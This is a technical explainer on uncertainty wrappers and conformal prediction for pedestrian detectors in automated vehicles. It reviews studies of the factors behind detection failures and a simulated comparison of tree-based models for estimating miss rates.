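$$u\le u_{\text{test}}+p_{\text{label}}.$$

In the stop sign example from Kläs and colleagues, wrong labels on 0.1% of the 100,000 test images lower the limit from 149 misses to 64. Developers can estimate the labelling error rate by having several people label the same data. Kläs and colleagues do not treat labelling errors as random, since images that are hard to label are often hard for the model too. For person detection, the most troublesome labelling error is overlooking a person, because that person never becomes a calibration case and the detector may well overlook them too.

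### Bounding many leaves at once

The confidence level applies to each leaf separately. In a tree with 256 leaves and bounds at 99% confidence, up to 2.6 bounds are too low on average, and the chance that at least one is too low can reach 92%. At 99.99% confidence, this chance is up to 2.5%.

A developer who wants all the bounds to hold together can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of leaves. For a joint confidence of 99.99% over 256 leaves, each leaf has a permitted failure chance of about 0.00004%. The bound for a leaf with 1,000 error-free cases rises moderately, from 0.92% to 1.5%, in exchange for a much stronger guarantee.

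Whether the correction is necessary depends on how the vehicle uses the bounds. If a vehicle drives faster wherever the bound is low enough, it relies on the lowest bounds in the tree, which are the most likely to be low by chance. A joint guarantee is therefore a safer basis for such a speed rule.

The same problem arises when a safety argument combines different bounds. Kläs and colleagues imagine a runtime check that catches 85 of about 200 failures. From this they derive, at 99.99% confidence, that the check catches at least 30% of all failures. They then combine this bound with the one on the failure rate and again state the result at 99.99% confidence. Since either bound could be wrong, the Bonferroni argument supports only 99.98%. The difference is small for two bounds but grows with each additional bound.

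### How many cases a low bound needs

The formula for an error-free leaf also gives the number of cases a developer needs for a target bound *u*:

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-\mathrm{CL})}{\ln(1-u)}\approx\frac{9.21}{u}\quad\text{for }\mathrm{CL}=99.99\%.$$

A bound of one in a million requires about 9.2 million independent cases in the same leaf, all without an error. Each error increases the number of cases required.

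| Target bound at 99.99% | No misses | One miss | Ten misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 920 | 1,200 | 2,800 |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 12,000 | 28,000 |
| 0.01% | 92,000 | 120,000 | 280,000 |
| One in a million | 9.2 million | 12 million | 28 million |

A detector that only just meets the target has almost no chance of passing such a test. Even if a detector's true miss rate were half of one in a million, the developers would need about 48 million cases for a 50% chance of passing, because they would have to allow for roughly 24 misses.

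Even if all 400,000 of Gerber and colleagues' simulated calibration cases had fallen into one leaf with no misses, the bound would have been 23 in a million. A test fleet of 100 cars, each meeting 100 new pedestrians a day in the right conditions, would take two and a half years to collect 9.2 million cases on real roads. The labels would also have to be almost perfect. Under the pessimistic rule of Kläs and colleagues, the bound can never fall below the labelling error rate, so one wrong label in a million would use up the entire one-in-a-million allowance.

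### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is another statistical method that works around a finished model. A wrapper keeps the model's answer and varies the bound on its error probability, whereas conformal prediction lets the user choose an error rate α and makes the answer wide enough to achieve it. For an uncertain image, the answer might be "pedestrian or cyclist" instead of "pedestrian". According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021), this works with any trained model and without assumptions about the distribution of the data.

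The common version, split conformal prediction, uses separate calibration data, as a wrapper does. Suppose a developer wants a range that contains the true left edge of a person's box with 90% probability, so α is 0.1. The developer measures how far the detector's left edge is from the true one in *n* = 99 calibration boxes and sorts these errors by size. The method takes the error at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=\lceil 100\times 0.9\rceil=90,$$

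which might be 6 pixels. For each new box, the range extends 6 pixels to either side of the detector's edge.

The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new box comes from the same source as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. In 90 of them, it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, and the true edge lies within the range. This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this as weaker than the usual assumption that the cases are independent and come from one distribution. Exchangeability fails if the conditions change after calibration, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the coverage may then fail too.

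Coverage is the share of cases in which the set or range contains the true value. The conformal guarantee applies to marginal coverage, which is the average over all situations. If 90% of persons appear in clear weather and 10% in fog, a method with 97% coverage in clear weather and 27% in fog has a marginal coverage of 90% and satisfies the guarantee.

The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, about 6% of calibrations produce ranges that cover less than 85% of new cases, and a developer who calibrates once may get one of these. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a guarantee for the coverage of a single calibrated predictor. A wrapper's confidence level serves the same purpose.

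Very low error rates are also difficult to guarantee with conformal prediction. For α = one in a million, the ranking argument requires at least 999,999 calibration cases, and with exactly that many, the range is as wide as the largest error among them. That minimum is about a ninth of what a wrapper needs, because the conformal guarantee has no separate confidence level. *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?* (2023) tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that even with state-of-the-art models it did not provide the guarantees that safety-critical applications would require.

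### Wrappers and conformal prediction compared

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods in its title with each other and with an estimate from inside the model, which has no probabilistic guarantee. The two methods both work from outside the model, but their guarantees differ.

| | Uncertainty wrapper | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
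| Output | One answer and a bound on its error probability | A set or range of answers |
| The user chooses | The confidence level | The error rate |
| The guarantee applies to | The cases in one leaf | All cases on average |
| An unlucky calibration set | Has a stated maximum probability | Disappears in the average |

The wrapper gave the most reliable error probabilities for single answers, which Jöckel and colleagues attribute to conformal prediction not being designed for this task. For prediction sets, combining the wrapper with conformal prediction worked best. The resulting sets adapted better to the difficulty of the input, and their coverage was more reliable within subgroups. All four researchers worked at the Fraunhofer institute where the wrapper originated, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

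The choice depends on what the next component can do with the result. A motion planner can use a range because it can keep clear of an enlarged box. A set is of little use for emergency braking, which depends on whether somebody is in the way. Apart from the empty set, the only possible sets are "yes", "no" and "yes or no", and *Theoretical Description*, part of the documentation for MAPIE, a software library for such methods, calls the last of these uninformative. Jöckel and colleagues chose wrappers for this reason in their blood-cell study, which also dealt with yes-or-no questions.

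### Conformal boxes in road scenes

Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, applied the method to the boxes predicted by a road-scene detector. They calculated a separate range for each of a box's four edge coordinates. The outer limits of these ranges form an enlarged box, which counts as a success if it contains the whole true box.

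The study compared ranges of fixed width with ranges that adapt to the object. In the unscaled version, every box grows by the same number of pixels. For the scaled version, Ries and colleagues used a detector that estimates both the position and the spread σ of each coordinate. They divided each calibration error by its σ before sorting, then multiplied the resulting limit by the σ of the new box. If the limit is 3, an edge with a σ of 1 pixel gets a margin of 3 pixels, and one with a σ of 4 pixels gets a margin of 12.

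Ries and colleagues trained one detector on each of two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD, and also ran the BDD detector on a third, CODA, which collects unusual road situations. For each dataset, they made 100 random splits of the detector's predictions, with 80% for calibration and 20% for evaluation. The table shows the results with α = 0.1 per coordinate and the detector's uncorrected σ. The interval score penalizes wide ranges and true edges that fall outside them.

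| Dataset | Predictions | Coverage, unscaled / scaled | IoU of enlarged and true box, unscaled / scaled | Interval score, scaled against unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1,589 | 75% / 72% | 75.0% / 80.4% | −18.4% |
| BDD | 37,189 | 74% / 72% | 43.2% / 46.2% | −8.2% |
| CODA | 4,931 | 72% / 70% | 44.8% / 50.6% | −11.1% |

Scaling made the boxes tighter on every dataset but lowered coverage by two or three percentage points. Recalibrating σ beforehand brought only small further gains. Coverage of the whole box can fall below 90% because α = 0.1 applies to each coordinate separately. By the Bonferroni argument, the guarantee for the whole box is only 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 60%, and a guarantee of 90% would require α = 0.025 per coordinate. The observed coverage is higher than 60% partly because errors in the four coordinates tend to occur together.

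Ries and colleagues also calibrated each object class separately, much as a wrapper calibrates each leaf. This improved the interval scores and barely changed the coverage, but some classes had fewer than the roughly 1,000 calibration cases that Angelopoulos and Bates recommend. They also assumed in this test that the true class was known, which it is not on the road. On KITTI, they therefore formed a set of possible classes for each object and used the widest range that any class in the set required. With α = 0.05 per coordinate, coverage was 88% both with and without scaling, and scaling raised the IoU from 59.0% to 70.2%.

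Ries and colleagues present CODA as a test under domain shift, a change in the kind of data. On CODA, the enlarged boxes enclosed a smaller share of the objects that the detector had placed badly, so calibration did not make up for a weaker detector. However, the calibration and evaluation cases both came from CODA, so the shift lay between the detector's training and its use. Exchangeability does not concern the training data, so it is unsurprising that coverage stayed well above 60%. A harder test would calibrate on BDD and evaluate on CODA, which is closer to what happens when a vehicle meets conditions its developers did not expect.

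Coverage in this study is also a share of the detector's predictions, so missed persons do not count. Suppose 100 persons are present, the detector finds 80, and the enlarged boxes contain 72 of them. The coverage is 90%, but 28 persons are not fully inside a box. A detector that found only 40 persons and enclosed 36 would have the same coverage. Wider margins do not help persons without a box. A wrapper calibrated for misses includes missed persons in its error rates, because every labelled person is a calibration case, detected or not.

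## Studies of the factors that make person detectors fail

A wrapper distinguishes situations only by the factors in its tree, so its developers need to know which factors are associated with detection errors. *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection* (Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer, 2020) covers all kinds of road users, about a quarter of them pedestrians. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) concentrates on pedestrians and also includes detectors that use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (Smajić, 2022), a Frankfurt master's thesis written in cooperation with Volkswagen, compares synthetic images with real ones.

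| | Ponn and colleagues | Kuznietsov and colleagues | Smajić |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 36,000 images from nuScenes | About 6,000 moments from nuScenes, with camera and lidar data | 145,518 synthetic images (KI-A) and 500 real ones (CityPersons) |
| Detectors | 3 camera | 3 camera, 3 lidar | 6 camera |
| Factors | 22 | About 25 | 21 |
| Correct detection | IoU of at least 0.5 | Centre less than 2 m from the true one | IoU of at least 0.25 |
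| Analysis | Range of detection rates, random forest | Two correlation measures, random forest | Graphs of performance against each factor |

The dataset nuScenes consists of 20-second drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. CityPersons shows German streets by day.

### Distance, size and occlusion

Ponn and colleagues grouped objects with similar values of a factor, calculated the share of objects detected in each group, and used the difference between the highest and lowest shares as the factor's influence. The size of the bounding box had the largest influence. The detectors found almost 90% of the larger objects but none whose boxes covered fewer than about 200 to 400 pixels. Detection rates fell again for very large boxes, presumably because an object that fills the image no longer shows the features that the network has learned. Detection rates were about 20 percentage points higher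 for objects facing towards or away from the camera than for objects seen from the side, and the detectors found adults roughly 10% more often than children. Because the method compares only the highest and lowest shares, and a group needed only a little over 100 objects to count, a factor can show a large influence even if its worst values are rare.

Kuznietsov and colleagues found that the camera detectors they tested missed 43–48% of pedestrians and the lidar detectors missed 15–37%. They ranked the factors by Kendall's tau, a correlation between −1 and 1 that shows whether detections become more or less frequent as a factor increases. Distance had a stronger negative correlation with detection for cameras than for lidar. The lidar detectors depended more on what the pedestrian was doing, and were more likely to miss people who were standing, sitting or lying down than people who were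 moving.

Kendall's tau can overlook a factor whose effect rises and then falls, so Kuznietsov and colleagues also calculated mutual information, which measures any kind of statistical dependence. The direction a pedestrian faced scored much higher on this measure than on Kendall's tau. That fits the earlier finding about side views, since detection gets worse as a person turns sideways and better again as they turn away. Neither measure gives the miss rate at a particular distance or angle, so wrapper developers can use the ranking to choose factors but still have to measure error rates themselves.

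Occlusion impaired all six of these detectors, the camera-based ones somewhat more than the others. In Smajić's synthetic images, most detectors performed well until about 40% of a person was hidden, and performance collapsed beyond 90%. In the real images, performance declined more or less steadily from the start. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) reports a similar decline for seven detectors at occlusion levels from 0 to 99%. Single-stage detectors, which predict boxes directly instead of first proposing regions to examine, were particularly prone to false detections and low scores at higher occlusion levels.

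Such results are difficult to compare because they define occlusion differently. The nuScenes labels have four classes, based on how much of a person is visible across all cameras combined, so somebody split between two camera images may still count as visible. CityPersons has no occlusion labels, so Smajić estimated occlusion with a formula fitted to synthetic pedestrians, using the area of the box and the number and arrangement of visible pixels. The formula was off by an average of 9.6 percentage points on other synthetic pedestrians, and its accuracy on real ones is uncertain. Because the formula includes box area, its occlusion estimates for real images also partly reflect size.

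What hides a pedestrian also matters. Feifel and colleagues distinguish pedestrians hidden by the surroundings, by other pedestrians, or by both. Detecting the front person in a group may be enough for a braking decision, so Smajić did not count a miss if the overlap between the person's box and a nearer pedestrian's box covered at least 60% of either box. Smajić also excluded people more than 50 metres away. These exclusions make the results more relevant to braking, but they also remove many of the hardest crowd scenes from the miss rates.

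### Weather, light and appearance

The next table lists the size of several effects in Smajić's study, as he read them from graphs. For factors that belong to a person, the figures are drops in the share of relevant persons found. For fog, sun and wetness, they are drops in the F1 score, which combines this share with the share of boxes that are correct and is therefore also affected by false detections.

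| Condition | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Very faint outline against the background | 50% | 50% |
| Brightly lit person | More than 30% | No effect |
| Considerable overlap with other pedestrians | More than 30% | No clear effect |
| Person cut off by the image edge | 10% (two-stage detectors), 20% (single-stage) | Not recorded |
| Dense fog | More than 50% | Not recorded |
| Sun close to the horizon | 10% | Not recorded |
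| Wet ground | Almost 10% | Not recorded |

Smajić concluded that 16 of the 21 factors limit performance. He rated four as severe in both datasets: occlusion, a faint outline, little variation in the grey values inside the box, and an unusual ratio of box width to height. The ratio is a less certain case because he attributed at least part of its effect to the small number of training images that show people in unusual poses, and he had defined a limiting factor as one whose effect does not simply come from a lack of training data. Brightness and contrast of the whole image had no convincing effect, and the data contained too little lens flare to draw a conclusion about it.

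Weather mattered far less in nuScenes. Kuznietsov and colleagues found only weak links between weather and misses, and Ponn and colleagues found that rain had the least influence of all the factors in their final model. These results reflect the dataset more than the effect of rain. The heaviest rainfall in the data used by Kuznietsov and colleagues was 3.4 mm/h, while heavy rain starts at about 6 mm/h. Visibility never fell below 6.3 km, while fog usually means visibility of less than 0.5 km. The weather figures also came from the nearest weather station and stayed the same throughout each 20-second drive, so the 6,000 moments from 150 drives contain at most 150 independent weather observations.

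A developer who relied on these rankings might leave rain and fog out of the wrapper, which would be harmless within the conditions of the dataset but dangerous in a scope that includes dense fog. Results vary widely even among studies designed to test weather. Ponn and colleagues cite earlier work in which bad weather reduced a standard accuracy measure by 3% to 27%.

### Factors that occur together

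Most of these results describe one factor at a time, which can mislead because the factors are linked. Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 persons. It misses 5% of near persons and 25% of far ones, and partial occlusion itself does not affect detection.

| | Near | Far | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 20 of 400 missed (5%) | 25 of 100 missed (25%) | 45 of 500 missed (9%) |
| Partly hidden | 5 of 100 missed (5%) | 100 of 400 missed (25%) | 105 of 500 missed (21%) |

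The last column shows a miss rate more than twice as high for occluded persons because most of them are far away in this example, rather than because of the occlusion itself.

Box size and distance are even more closely linked, because a person's height in the image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance. In the images used by Feifel and colleagues, an adult at 22 metres is about 190 pixels tall. A child 1.1 metres tall at the same distance would be about 123 pixels tall, the same as the adult at 34 metres. A lower detection rate for children may therefore be due to their size in the image rather than their age. Comparing children with adults of the same pixel height would help to separate the two effects.

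Random forests can take several factors into account at once. Ponn and colleagues trained one for each detector to predict from the factors alone whether the detector would find an object. They first removed factors they could predict from the others, unless removing them lowered accuracy too much, which left 15 of the 22. The forests were right in 81–85% of cases. The forest for the detector RetinaNet was right in 82.6%, whereas always predicting "found" would have been right in 69%. It identified 73% of the missed objects and 87% of the found ones. In a preliminary comparison, a single decision tree, which is easier to read and is the usual model in a wrapper, reached 77.3% against 82.8% for the forest.

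Both nuScenes studies explained the forest's predictions with SHAP values, which divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the factors. For RetinaNet, the average prediction was 0.629, and the forest predicted 0.600 for one pedestrian. The pedestrian's short distance raised the prediction, and the small box lowered it. Distance largely determines box size, so these two contributions are hard to interpret as separate causes. The ranking of factors also depended on the method. Box size had the widest range of detection rates, but occlusion and object type had the highest average SHAP values.

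In the study by Kuznietsov and colleagues, the factors that appeared important changed most for the lidar detector PointPillars. Posture, speed and occlusion were important according to mutual information, while the forest relied mainly on the pedestrian's length, the distance and the location. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that several equally accurate models can use the same data in different ways, so the factors a forest relies on do not reveal what causes the detector's errors.

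A wrapper doesn't have to identify which factors cause misses, as long as the factors occur together during operation as they did in the data used to build it. In the invented example, a wrapper that used only occlusion would correctly estimate a miss rate of 9% for fully visible persons, but on a wide, open road where most of them are far away, the actual rate would rise towards 25%.

### What simulation can vary

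Recorded data contain only the combinations of conditions that happened to occur. Bunzel, Geibler and Klause (2024), in *Measuring the Effects of Environmental Influences on Object Detection*, cite the lack of labels for weather strength as a reason to simulate snow, fog and wind. A simulator can increase the fog around a pedestrian while keeping everything else the same, so any change in the result must come from the fog. It can also create dangerous scenes without putting anyone at risk.

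Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, added hand-made occlusions to a test set of recorded images and compared a network for whole bodies with networks for upper or lower bodies. The street and lighting stay the same, so the effect of distance can't be mistaken for that of occlusion. The two partial-body networks performed about as well as the whole-body network where the whole-body network's performance was at least 0.75.

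Simulation also lets researchers test combined conditions. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, used the driving simulator CARLA to test five detectors on a stop sign. Poor light from fog or a low sun had the greatest effect, and performance dropped when occlusion and bad weather occurred together. A stop sign has a fixed shape and colour, so the effects may differ in size for people. The paper's stopping distances, however, apply to any obstacle. At 48 km/h and with a reaction time of one second, a car needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 on wet. In rain, a car must therefore detect people from further away, and distant people are harder for a camera to detect even in good weather.

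Even in a synthetic dataset, factors can vary together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In KI-A, detection was worst under a clear sky and about 5% better under a partly cloudy one. Smajić suspects that other factors vary along with the sky, and a low, dazzling sun could be one of them. Synthetic and real images can also give opposite results. People very close to the camera were harder to detect in KI-A but easiest in CityPersons. Bright lighting affected detection only in KI-A, although Smajić points out that chance could have a large effect on results from only 500 real test images.

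### Sorting factors by their source

The studies mostly chose their factors from those already recorded in a dataset. A developer who wants a more complete list can start from the possible sources of error, which *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) divides into self, environment and target. The self is the vehicle with its sensors, the target is the object to be detected, and the environment is everything else, such as rain, streetlights and parked cars.

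The framework has three parts. A state tree lists the sources and the variables that describe them, such as the height of the sun or the camera's exposure time. A factor tree shows how sources combine into a factor and how the factor affects detection. For example, sunlight enters the vehicle's camera and causes glare, which saturates part of the image and hides a target there. The third part, the perceptual factor model, calculates the uncertainty from the factors or directly from the states of the sources. This model could be a neural network or another probabilistic model, and for detection it outputs the probability that the detector will find the target.

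This resembles a wrapper's quality impact model, but Williams does not prescribe a confidence bound and presents no experiment. The framework's practical value is its factor tree, which makes developers spell out how factors interact. For example, occlusion depends on the positions of the camera, the obstacle and the person, so it belongs to all three branches.

The earlier account by Czarnecki and Salay also includes errors that arise during development. Their seven influence factors cover the process from defining a pedestrian to using the trained detector.

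| Influence factor | Example for pedestrians | Assess in operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague concept | Does a person on a scooter count? | No |
| Coverage of the development data | No scenes with children in costumes | No |
| Situation | Distance, occlusion, poor light | Yes |
| Sensor properties | Low resolution, limited range | Yes |
| Labelling | A labeller overlooks a person | No |
| Model | The network has learned too little about wheelchairs | Yes |
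| Operational domain | A camera out of alignment, a new kind of street | Yes |

These factors influence one another. A vague concept makes labellers disagree, and gaps in the development data increase the model's uncertainty. SET describes the third and fourth rows in more detail but has no branch for labelling errors or gaps in the training data. Such problems cannot be measured while the vehicle is driving, so a wrapper can account for them only through its calibration data and, if the labels are wrong, through an allowance for labelling errors.

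Czarnecki and Salay put distance, occlusion and light in a single category, whereas SET separates the target from its environment. This separation is useful for runtime estimates because a vehicle can observe the environment even if it has missed the target.

### Factors that a vehicle can measure

A system can measure rain, the sun's angle and, if it has a light sensor, the brightness of the surroundings whether or not the detector finds anyone. Williams suggests using onboard sensors or online weather reports for fog. Reports are the weaker option because rain, cloud and wind can differ within a few kilometres, as Kuznietsov and colleagues note. Some properties of the image are also easy to calculate. Smajić found that the F1 score was more than 10% lower in synthetic images with very few edges, which may indicate blur, and suggests measuring edges to identify images in which the detector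 is likely to do worse.

Distance, size and orientation are also easy to obtain for false detections, because each one has a box. Kuznietsov and colleagues took these values from the detector's boxes and found that camera detectors produced more false pedestrians at greater distances. They suggest that a random forest trained on these data could serve as a runtime monitor. The values taken from the boxes can be wrong, however, because a box without a person has no true distance.

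Studies measured the effects of distance, occlusion, posture and outline on misses using labels, which exist for every person in a test but not on the road. A vehicle therefore cannot read most of the factors with the largest effects on misses from its detector while driving.

### Estimates for people the detector has missed

A second sensor could provide the distance. On nuScenes, the best lidar detector missed 15% of pedestrians, and the camera detector SpatialDETR missed 47%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 7% of pedestrians (0.47 × 0.15). In the worst case, the camera would also miss everyone the lidar missed, raising the share to 15%. The true share is probably above 7% because occlusion affects both sensors.

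The lidar detector gives a distance only for people it has found, and the vehicle can already brake for them. The people both sensors miss are in the greatest danger, and no distance is available for them. Calibrating the wrapper only on people with a lidar distance would leave out these difficult cases and make the miss rate look too low. The raw lidar measurements may be more useful than the lidar detector's output. They could show, for example, that a van 10 metres ahead hides the pavement behind it. Using them would require aligning the two sensors precisely and recording calibration data with both.

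An estimate for an assumed person needs no second sensor. Williams lists such hypothetical targets among the possible inputs to a perceptual factor model. The vehicle could calculate separate estimates for an adult, a child and somebody half hidden behind a parked car. Ordinary calibration data are enough, because the distance and occlusion of every labelled person in them are known. But the developers must decide which people to assume, and an estimate for a fully visible adult would be too optimistic for a half-hidden child.

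The result is also conditional, since it states how often the detector would miss a person *if* one were there. To find the probability that somebody is there despite an empty output, the vehicle also needs the probability π that a person is present before it looks. With *m* for the miss probability, and ignoring false detections, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{person}\mid\text{no detection})=\frac{\pi m}{\pi m+1-\pi}.$$

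If π is 1%, the result is 0.1% for a miss probability of 10% and 0.4% for a miss probability of 40%. The value of π has to be estimated from separate data and differs greatly between a school entrance and a motorway.

A wrapper could also give each region around the vehicle its own estimate. Ponn and colleagues calculated detection rates for tiles of 5 degrees by 5 metres and found lower rates at the edges of each camera's view, where objects are often only partly visible. On a flat road, a person's position in the image roughly indicates their distance, because the feet of nearer people appear lower. Calculating this distance requires the camera's height and tilt, and a slope or a bump introduces errors.

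Estimating a bound for each small region takes a lot of data. A full circle with a radius of 50 metres contains 720 such tiles. The test set of Ponn and colleagues had 29,508 pedestrians, an average of 41 per tile. Even if the detector had found all 41, the bound at 99.99% confidence would be 20%. A bound of 1% in every tile would require about 660,000 pedestrians, all detected. Developers could merge tiles, for instance by distance alone, but the bounds would then no longer distinguish the centre of the image from its edge. They would still need to measure occlusion separately, since the same region can be empty in one image and contain a parked van in the next.

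None of these studies tested such estimates for missed people on the road. If no suitable measurement is available, developers can only leave the factor out and accept an estimate averaged over its values.

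## Simulated tests of wrappers on pedestrian detection

A simulator records the distance and occlusion of every pedestrian, including those the detector misses, so researchers can use it to test a wrapper with factors that a real vehicle could not measure. The Fraunhofer institute where the wrapper originated published two such tests. The 2020 test accompanied Kläs and Jöckel's framework and examined the steps of building a wrapper. The 2022 test compared the usual decision tree with five smoother models.

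### What scoping, grouping, calibration and confidence limits contribute

The 2020 test used the Brier score and its components to examine four steps: limiting the scope, grouping cases in a tree, calibrating the error rates and adding a confidence limit. On their poster, Kläs and Jöckel match each step with the component it improves. The poster contains no figures and takes its worked example from traffic signs, so it supports the direction of these effects but not their size.

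The lower variance from scope checks and the higher resolution from grouping are largely arithmetic effects. If a detector misses 80 of 800 pedestrians within 25 metres and 120 of 200 further away, its overall miss rate is 20% and the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A scope check that excludes the distant pedestrians lowers the miss rate to 10% and the variance to 0.09. The Brier score improves, although neither the detector nor the tree has changed. The vehicle still has to deal with the 200 distant pedestrians, and the wrapper now offers no assurance about them.

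Splitting a group in two leaves the resolution unchanged if both halves have the same miss rate and raises it if their miss rates differ, even if only by chance. A high resolution is therefore a good sign only when the groups are large enough to give reliable miss rates. This condition matters a great deal for the 2022 results.

Calibration matters more the further the weather in the training data is from the weather in normal driving. The effect of the confidence limit depends on how many calibration cases each leaf contains.

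### The 2022 experiment

Gerber and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to record images of pedestrians crossing the road up to 25 metres away. A simulated car drove automatically through a town with other cars, trucks, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians.

Gerber and colleagues used a YOLOv3 detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They did not tune it because they wanted to study the wrapper rather than the detector. They counted a pedestrian as detected at an IoU of 0.25 or more.

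| Dataset | Simulated weather | Cases | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | All conditions equally often | 1,204,119 | Build the models |
| Calibration | Sampled from ten years of German weather records | 402,040 | Set the estimates at 99.99% confidence |
| Evaluation | Sampled from the same records | 400,884 | Calculate the Brier score |

The researchers trained several versions of each model and kept the one with the best Brier score. When versions scored about the same, they kept the one with the lowest unreliability. They describe no separate dataset for this choice. If they used the evaluation data, the published scores are too good, though probably only slightly, given the large number of cases.

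### Why a tree's estimate jumps

A camera sees a pedestrian at 14.9 metres about as well as one at 15.1 metres, but a tree with a split at 15 metres may give the two very different estimates. In the tree by Gerber and colleagues, for example, the estimate jumps from 16% to 43% at 11.45 metres.

Such a jump can cause problems for a vehicle that acts on the estimate. A car at 30 km/h covers more than 8 metres per second, so it crosses these thresholds constantly as it approaches a person. If its distance measurement is off by up to 10 centimetres, the estimate near a threshold could alternate between 16% and 43% while the scene hardly changes. A car set to brake when the estimate exceeds 30% would then repeatedly start and stop braking.

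Gerber and colleagues looked for models that would smooth these transitions and still be readable, fast and accurate. They excluded boosting, which builds a model from many small trees with different weights, because they expected the weights to be hard to interpret. That left random forests, single fuzzy or soft trees, and groups of either kind.

### How forests, fuzzy trees and soft trees smooth the jump

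A random forest averages the estimates of many ordinary trees. Each tree is trained on its own random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, and can use only some of the factors at each split, so the trees' thresholds differ slightly. If ten trees each jump from 16% to 43% at ten different distances between 11.0 and 11.9 metres, the average climbs in ten steps of 2.7 percentage points. The steps get smaller with more trees but never disappear.

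A fuzzy tree lets a case belong partly to several branches. On their slides, Gerber and colleagues give an example that divides distance into three overlapping sets, which one could call near, medium and far. The sets have their peaks at 2.37, 15.14 and 24.42 metres. Between the first two peaks, the membership in "near" falls in a straight line from 1 to 0:

$$\text{near}(d)=\frac{15.14-d}{15.14-2.37}$$

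For a pedestrian at 8.76 metres, the result is 0.5, so half of the case goes down the near branch and half down the medium one. The near branch then asks for the type of pedestrian. Such a category has no values in between, so this half arrives undivided in a leaf with an uncertainty of 38%. The medium branch divides its half again, equally between a leaf with 8% and a leaf with 24%. The estimate is the weighted sum:

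$$0.5\times38\%+0.25\times8\%+0.25\times24\%=27\%$$

If the pedestrian stood 10 centimetres further away and the other weights stayed the same, the estimate would change by only 0.2 percentage points.

A soft tree also sends each case down both branches of a split, but it sets the weights with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With a sigmoid in place of the hard split at 11.45 metres, the estimate for distance *d* would be

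$$u(d)=(1-g)\times16\%+g\times43\%,\qquad g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(d-11.45)}}.$$

The steepness *s* sets how gradually the estimate changes. If *s* is 1 per metre, the estimate is 23% one metre before the old threshold, 29.5% at the threshold and 36% one metre beyond it. If *s* is 10 per metre, the estimates one metre to either side are 16% and 43% again, and the soft tree behaves almost like an ordinary one. Training adjusts the steepness by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the error.

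In the original method, every split of a soft tree uses all factors. Gerber and colleagues restricted each split to the factor that contributed most, so that people could still read the tree. They also tested fuzzy forests and bagged soft trees, which average several fuzzy or soft trees.

Smoothing makes the result harder to check. An ordinary tree of height eight uses one path for each case, while a soft tree of the same height can have 256 leaves that all contribute to one estimate, and a group of such trees multiplies that number. Gerber and colleagues consider fuzzy trees still readable at heights of about five to eight, which seems optimistic for a reviewer who has to follow every weighted path. They also warn about computing time where it is very limited.

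Some factors change the miss rate abruptly, and smoothing would blur this real difference. Gerber and colleagues recommend turning such factors into categories beforehand, because all the methods keep hard boundaries between categories.

### Results for the six models

When the researchers varied one factor for a sample pedestrian, the ordinary tree's estimate changed sharply at the thresholds, the forest's changed less, and the fuzzy and soft models gave the smoothest curves. The table shows the quality of the estimates. Its third column gives each model's improvement on the variance of 0.2028, which is the score of an estimator that always outputs the average miss rate.

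| Model | Brier score | Better than the average by | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.1218 | 40% | 0.1211 | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.1191 | 41% | 0.0065 | 0.1126 | 0.0592 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.1357 | 33% | 0.0125 | 0.1232 | 0.0762 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.1380 | 32% | 0.0041 | 0.1339 | 0.0861 |
| Soft tree | 0.1624 | 20% | 0.00001 | 0.1624 | 0.1066 |
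| Bagged soft trees | 0.1628 | 20% | 0.00001 | 0.1628 | 0.1075 |

The variance also implies the detector's miss rate, *r*. Solving *r*(1 − *r*) = 0.2028 gives either 28% or 72%. The lower value must be right, because the tree on the slides by Gerber and colleagues starts from an overall uncertainty of about 28%. YOLOv3 therefore missed more than a quarter of the pedestrians, even though all of them were within 25 metres.

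The ordinary tree did well. Its resolution, the variance minus the unspecificity, is 0.082. The square root of that is 0.29, so the miss rate in a typical leaf differed from the 28% average by about 29 percentage points. The example tree on the slides has leaves with uncertainties from 5% to 93%. An average error rate would hide these differences, which are large enough to matter to a vehicle.

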